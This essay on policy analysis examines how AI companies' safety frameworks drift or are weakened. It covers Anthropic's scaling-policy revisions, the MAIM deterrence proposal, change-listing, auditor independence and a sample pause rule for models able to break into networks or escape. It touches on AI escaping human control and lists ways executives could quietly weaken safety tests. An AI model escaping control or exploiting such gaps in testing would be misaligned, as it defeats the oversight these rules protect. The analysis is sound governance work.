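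The halt in publication is the most likely case of drift. The centre's founders wanted it to spread knowledge about testing, and nobody has publicly explained how halting publication serves that aim. The halt may have been partly temporary, since on 24 November the centre asked for public comments on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", or how much AI adds to what people can do without it (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). Guidance on how to test is useful, but the public cannot learn from it how particular models performed.

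### A word changes its meaning

The "SI" in the title of that guidance stands for "super intelligence". In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", and later called it "a much more accurate term". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still write "AI". Others have complied, including NASA, whose introduction to artificial intelligence is now titled *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024).

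The meaning of "super intelligence" has clearly mutated in government use. The term used to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond the best human minds in nearly every field, but the US government now applies it to everything from chatbots to a schools competition. Trump made the change openly, but it could still cause confusion. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a government website, says the country is in a "race" for super intelligence and intends to win it. Under the older definition, this would be a plan to build something that might escape human control, but the government may mean little more than leading in AI.

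### Deterrence borrowed from the Cold War

The older sense matters for the deterrence proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They argued against a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which an advisory commission had recommended to Congress in late 2024. They expected that such a project would typically end in extreme escalation.

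"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state that builds a superintelligence endangers every other state's survival if it loses control of it, and has the others at its mercy if it doesn't. Rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it succeeds, escalating from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. If every government knows this, none should try to race ahead. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

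The proposal is more limited than its name suggests. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would limit sabotage to destabilising projects and leave ordinary uses of AI alone. They also suggested setting out the steps of escalation in advance, building data centres far from cities and using inspections to reassure rivals. Deterrence was one part of a strategy that also covered keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying economically competitive.

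*Against racing to AGI* (2025) shares their opposition to a race but objects that threats of sabotage could lead to war. It also argues that the arrangement becomes unstable if states protect their projects well, because cyberattacks and sabotage no longer work and only missile strikes remain as a threat. This is a serious problem for the proposal, since governments also have good reasons to protect AI projects from thieves and terrorists.

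The analogy with nuclear weapons has another weakness. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack, which is usually hard to mistake. MAIM requires a state to recognise from outside when a rival's research has become too dangerous. Anthropic struggled to tell whether its own models had crossed a research threshold, even with full access to them. A foreign intelligence service would know less and might have to decide whether to bomb a data centre.

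No government appears to have adopted MAIM publicly, and American policy seems incompatible with it. On its website, the government promises to win a race, not to accept mutual restraint. In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which brings federal agencies, companies and national laboratories together to use AI for science. His order compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The mission isn't the superintelligence project that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned about, but the comparison suggests little enthusiasm for their advice. RAND has proposed a different approach, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*. Under its plan, the United States would keep its options open by investing in safety, ways to verify future agreements and emergency planning.

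No government has publicly adopted MAIM, but this is weak evidence about secret plans, since a state preparing to sabotage a rival's data centres would not announce it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also argued that MAIM already describes the position states are in, whether or not they endorse it. That makes the idea hard to test, because an absence of attacks could mean that deterrence works or that no project has yet alarmed a rival enough to provoke one. None of the labels fits MAIM yet, because there is no official version to compare with the original.

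## How can a policy's purpose be protected without freezing its mistakes?

No government has published a version of MAIM, so later readings have no official text to depart from. Most of the other policies examined here had one, and successors changed them anyway. If a text is easy to amend, successors will probably amend it when it becomes inconvenient, which is when the drafters most wanted it to hold. But making it hard to amend also forces successors to live with the drafters' errors.

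Some AI policies are too easy to change, and others stay fixed for too long. Anthropic's board could drop the promise to pause because nobody outside the company had to agree. The European Commission has left its compute threshold at 10²⁵ operations even though far more models now reach it than in 2024. The Montreal Protocol's drafters largely avoided both problems by making the numbers easy to adjust and the treaty itself hard to change. Several of the safeguards below are meant to copy that division.

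### The price of changing course

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government that always does what seems best at the time can end up worse off than one that follows a rule. If people expect the government to build flood defences once there are houses on a flood plain, they will build the houses. Similarly, engineers who expect management to waive a safeguard at launch have little reason to finish it on time.

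A rule that nobody can ever break would freeze a policy's mistakes. Susanne Lohmann argued in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) that a government should be able to overrule its central bank, but only with a penalty large enough that it would do so in a real emergency and not under ordinary temptation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reasons similarly about Anthropic in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Mowshowitz accepts that dropping the promise to pause may have been right, but thinks the company should still face consequences for breaking it.

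Suppose a company could earn $50 million by skipping a safety test and launching early, while obeying a badly mistaken rule would cost it $500 million. If breaking a rule costs the company $200 million in lost trust and departing staff, it will run the test but abandon the mistaken rule. This works only because the $200 million loss falls between the other two amounts. If competition raises the value of skipping the test to $500 million, any loss large enough to prevent that will also make the company keep following the mistaken rule. Someone then has to judge whether the company would be skipping a needed safeguard or abandoning a mistaken rule, so independent review becomes more important as competition intensifies.

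Companies with voluntary frameworks also choose their own penalties, and there is some evidence that people do this badly. For *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John offered low-income savers in the Philippines an account with regular deposits and let them set the penalty for missing one. Savings rose on average, but 55 percent of the people who took the account defaulted, probably because they had picked penalties too small to change their behaviour. Companies differ from households, but they have at least as much reason to choose lenient penalties for themselves.

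### What drafters can write into the text

Drafters can state a policy's purpose and name the readings they reject, which mainly protects against mutation. If Kennan had written in 1947 that containment did not mean defending every country, readers of the "X" article could have quoted him against the broader doctrine. That might not have restrained Nitze, who quoted the warning against excessive armament and then set it aside. Stating a purpose can also lose the policy support, because people who would sign a vague text may disagree about a clear one.

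A successor can get around a policy's stated purpose by restating it more broadly. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to ensure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". Almost any release could meet that aim if the person weighing the benefits is optimistic enough.

Attaching costs and staff to a policy from the start protects against decoupling, and against surprises like the one that followed when Acheson left the cost figures out of NSC-68. People whose jobs depend on the policy are likely to notice if it stops mattering. But a company can reorganise those people without changing the framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders could settle the matter only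 if the company had published how many people were supposed to be doing the work.

People usually object that a published budget will become hard to change, as Johnson's $13 billion ceiling did. A share of the company's computing power is safer than a fixed sum because it grows with the models. But managers can still meet a staffing target while giving the people counted toward it other work.

Naming the person who decides prevents the confusion that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks. Anthropic does this fairly well. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. But the same officer also proposes amendments, interprets the policy, approves releases and receives complaints about violations. This makes it clear whom to blame, but it also means that a chief executive who wanted a different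 policy in practice would need to replace only one person. Letting someone who cannot propose amendments interpret the policy would make this harder, but it would also slow decisions.

Measurable triggers limit how far a later team can stretch words like "severe". The best evidence for them is still OpenAI's pause in some of its work on Astra, which followed from a threshold the company had written down over a year earlier. The drawback is that people start optimizing for the test, and a successor can weaken the trigger by making the test easier. Anthropic now argues that it cannot specify in detail which evaluations will show that a future model is dangerous, so it asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained. Such an argument can include evidence that a fixed test would miss, but it constrains a company only if the person who must approve it is willing to reject it.

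Review and expiry dates are meant to keep rules from becoming fixed, but drafters need to consider what happens if nobody acts. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. Supporters failed to win a vote to extend the ban, so it lapsed in 2004 without opponents having to repeal it. A safety framework that expired in the same way would reward a company for doing nothing. It makes more sense for only the framework's numbers and exceptions to expire, with a stricter rule taking over if the company doesn't renew them. Renewal can still become a formality. Congress gave several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date, then kept extending some of them until 2020.

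### Listing every change

California requires a company to justify a material change to its framework, and the EU code calls for a changelog explaining how and why the text changed. Zhu argues that this is the wrong information to require, because a company can explain at length why it revised a framework without telling readers which commitments changed. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text.

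Some evidence suggests that existing duties are not enough. Companies failed to clearly identify 60 percent of material changes in the three revisions Zhu traced from before California's law took effect, and 67 percent in the five from afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference, but there is no sign of improvement. A list would also help auditors, because if they check a company only against its current text, they accept every unannounced weakening as the new standard.

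The duty would take little work, since a company that has just rewritten its framework presumably knows what it changed. Making the list useful is harder. Zhu warns that companies could comply in form only, for example by marking every edit and leaving readers to find the ones that matter. Even the short revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 of Anthropic's policy contained 15 marked edits. Six were editorial, and the other nine produced five material changes. Zhu counted 86 material changes in the rewrite that became version 3.0, so a marked-up copy would have shown edits to most of the text.

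Zhu also suggests that a marked-up copy would automatically satisfy the duty. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement to state a direction, because nothing Anthropic published about version 3.1 gave the direction of two of the five changes. Regulators would do better to require both a marked-up copy and a list of changes. Readers could use the copy to check whether the list is complete, and the list would commit the company to a description that others can challenge.

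Someone also has to check the changes between versions. The EU's AI Office receives the full text of every update, so it could compare versions without any new law. Members of the public need the old texts to do the same, but companies do not always keep them available. Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but according to Zhu the company has withdrawn the first three, so readers have to take the changelog on trust.

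A list of changes to a policy's text does not show when staff begin to interpret the same text differently. Such a list would not have included OpenAI's disputed interpretation of its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. Companies could disclose some of these changes by publishing their rulings on ambiguous sentences, as tax authorities do.

### Reviewers who can afford to disagree

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) makes the usual case for outside assessment, that it can confirm a company's safety claims and catch its blind spots. Whether it succeeds depends heavily on who chooses and pays the assessor.

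The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with these audits. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements found that 59 percent did. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other teams repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the plants they inspected cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment does not show which mattered most.

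Anthropic's rules for external reviewers address some of the same problems. A reviewer may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there, and should not depend entirely on AI companies for income. But Anthropic still selects the reviewer, subject to approval by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Reviewers also comment only after the chief executive has approved the Risk Report. They receive it within a week of the board and have 30 days to respond. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers the report. A separate yearly review checks only whether the company followed its own procedures, so it could find full compliance with a policy that had stopped reducing risk.

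Review also exposes secrets, and few organisations have both the expertise and the independence to do it. Williams and Freund reply that a promise by Anthropic to use such reviewers would encourage people to set up more of these organisations. OpenAI has backed two California bills that might also help: SB 813, on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors. Neither the bills nor the promise would stop a company from giving its reviewers a narrow question. The Gujarat auditors had a legal limit to measure against, but reviewers of a safety framework usually have to use the company's own standard.

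### Staff, trustees and original authors

People inside a company usually see drift first, but they may have a lot to lose by talking about it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after press reports. Anthropic now promises not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns, and lets staff report possible violations anonymously. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member receives it. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks.

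These channels work best for violations. An engineer who discovers that the company skipped a required test has something definite to report, but one who thinks colleagues have gradually come to accept easier tests may not. Drift often involves no breach of the rules as everyone now reads them, so employees need a way to object to a policy as well as to report violations of it.

The US State Department has had a Dissent Channel since 1971. Diplomats can use it to send objections, and the Policy Planning Staff, Kennan's old office, is responsible for getting them an answer. In 2016, 51 officials used it to argue for military strikes against the Syrian government, but the policy stayed the same. That is roughly what one should expect, because a dissent channel ensures that leaders hear an objection and leaves a record for later, but doesn't require them to change course. Truman's officials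 also heard Kennan's objections to NSC-68, and the administration adopted it anyway.

Requiring a board or trustees to approve any loosening of a policy gives objectors more power. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals. But the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy itself, so it could remove this veto without the Trust's consent. The Trust has some indirect influence because it can elect some of the directors. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust is better than nothing but puts little faith in it, given its membership and the company's record.

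Formal power can also fail when someone uses it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was returning and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. This showed that a board cannot rely on its formal powers if staff and investors would rather replace the board than accept its decision.

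Giving authors a continuing role would preserve their knowledge of why a rule exists, which would have helped the hypothetical company that replaced its outside testers without asking the one remaining drafter. But authors may change their minds, and Karnofsky led the rewrite of the policy he had helped to inspire. An author's veto would not have saved the promise to pause, and it could let founders protect their mistakes for as long as they stayed interested. It seems better to let authors and dissenters publish a comment alongside any revision, and leave the decision to people who are accountable for it.

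### Honest goals or firm promises?

All of this assumes a firm commitment is worth protecting. Karnofsky argued for version 3.0 partly on the grounds that ambitious but achievable goals lead to more work than requirements nobody expects to meet. Williams and Freund conclude that it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave a promise in the policy that the company won't follow. Mowshowitz agrees that announcing the change early was more honest than quietly breaking the promise later or changing the policy just before a release.

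Another reason to avoid empty promises is that other people plan around them. According to Mowshowitz, some people decided how much to support Anthropic, or made career choices, because of what they believed it had promised. A modest goal would have misled them less.

One objection is that a company that sets its own goals and grades its own results has not constrained itself very much. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic now has "no commitments, only statements of intent", which goes a little too far. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections, and says it will strive not to lower a Roadmap goal simply because it cannot achieve it. It also keeps old Roadmaps online, so readers can check whether a goal has become easier. But so far these goals have not forced the company to give up anything that outsiders can see. Anthropic's first choice between an important goal and a valuable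 release will be much more informative than the goals it has met.

Mowshowitz has more hope for companies that take a stand now than for those that promise to take one later, and has pledged to admit being wrong if Anthropic makes a long and costly pause. It is too early to tell whether the halt to general releases that became public on 30 November will be such a pause.

The two sides disagree less about procedures than about outcomes. A company can guarantee that it will fund a team, publish its test results and list every change, because rivals don't control any of these. It can also guarantee the minimum staffing and board approval that Williams and Freund suggested. But it can't guarantee that it will solve a research problem, or that stopping will be wise whatever its rivals do. Firm promises about procedure combined with honest goals about results would probably have served Anthropic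 better in 2023 than a promise to pause that it came to regard as unworkable. However, they would not have given many outsiders the assurance they wanted that the company would stop.

### Redrafting "we will pause if appropriate"

A company that wants to give that assurance has to write something stronger than "we will pause if appropriate". Anthropic said something similar in April 2026, when it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it deemed this appropriate. The clarification is reasonable, but any company has this freedom without writing it down. The table shows how an imaginary company might turn "we will pause if appropriate" into a commitment about cyberattacks.

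| Part | Redrafted text |
|---|---|
| Purpose | This rule keeps any model that can break into well-protected computer systems by itself under our control and away from attackers. A rival's release of a similar model is not a reason to relax it. |
| Trigger | The model takes over at least 3 of 20 test networks without human help, or we have not finished the test by the planned date. An outside firm builds the networks and keeps them secret from us. |
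| What stops | Within 24 hours we stop training and using the model, except for safety tests in isolation. We resume when an outside team has spent 400 hours trying to make the model escape and has failed. |
| Decider | The head of safety declares the pause. Only the board can end it early, by a recorded vote with published reasons. |
| Budget | Twelve full-time staff run the tests. The board accepts in advance that a pause may last eight weeks and cost $400 million. |
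| Amendment | The board can tighten this rule at once. To loosen it, the board needs the trustees' consent and must give 60 days' notice, with a list of changes and any objections from staff or the original drafters. A looser rule does not apply to models already in training. |
| Expiry | The figure of 3 networks expires after 18 months. Until the board renews or replaces it, one network is enough. The duty to pause does not expire. |

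The budget assumes that delaying the model costs $50 million a week. A board that finds $400 million unacceptable should say so before adopting the rule, while it can still honestly choose a weaker one. The clause on models already in training addresses situations like OpenAI's with Astra, when it had to define adequate safeguards for a nearly finished product. An unfinished test triggers the pause because a company could otherwise avoid pausing by testing late.

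The rule could easily be wrong. The test networks might be so easy that harmless models take over three of them, or 400 hours might be far too few. The board can correct the first mistake quickly by publicly ending the pause, and the second by tightening the rule.

Suppose a new chief executive thinks the rule is a nuisance and wants to weaken it without an amendment. The rule leaves open how many times the model may try each network, so the executive could have the testers allow fewer attempts. If the model succeeds on any single attempt with a probability of 10 percent, independently of the others, then five attempts give it a 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent, chance of taking over each network. It should take over about eight of the 20, and the chance that it reaches the three needed for a pause is over 99 percent. With only one attempt per network, it should take over two, and the chance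 of a pause falls to about 32 percent, even though the model is just as dangerous.

The drafters could specify five attempts, but the chief executive could then shorten each attempt or give the model worse tools. There are other routes as well:

- Appoint a head of safety who dislikes declaring pauses.
- Keep the twelve testers but give them product work too.
- Copy the paused model, train the copy a little further and call it a new model that has not yet reached its test date.
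- Wait for the trustees' terms to end and help choose replacements who will consent to a looser rule.

Publishing the full test conditions would expose the change in attempts, and a reviewer with access to the training records could spot the copied model. The appointments are harder to deal with because a new head of safety might have good reasons for reading the rule differently.

Adding more clauses can make a policy too hard to amend. Hacker expects people to reinterpret a rule when it is hard to rewrite and leaves them room for judgement. If the trustees refuse every amendment, or 60 days is too long in a fast-moving industry, even a successor who has found a real error will be tempted to fix it by changing the test without amending the policy. The drafters would then lose the published list and the objections that went with it. They should make the amendment procedure demanding enough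 that the board has to defend a looser rule, but easy enough that a successor with a good case would rather use it than avoid it.
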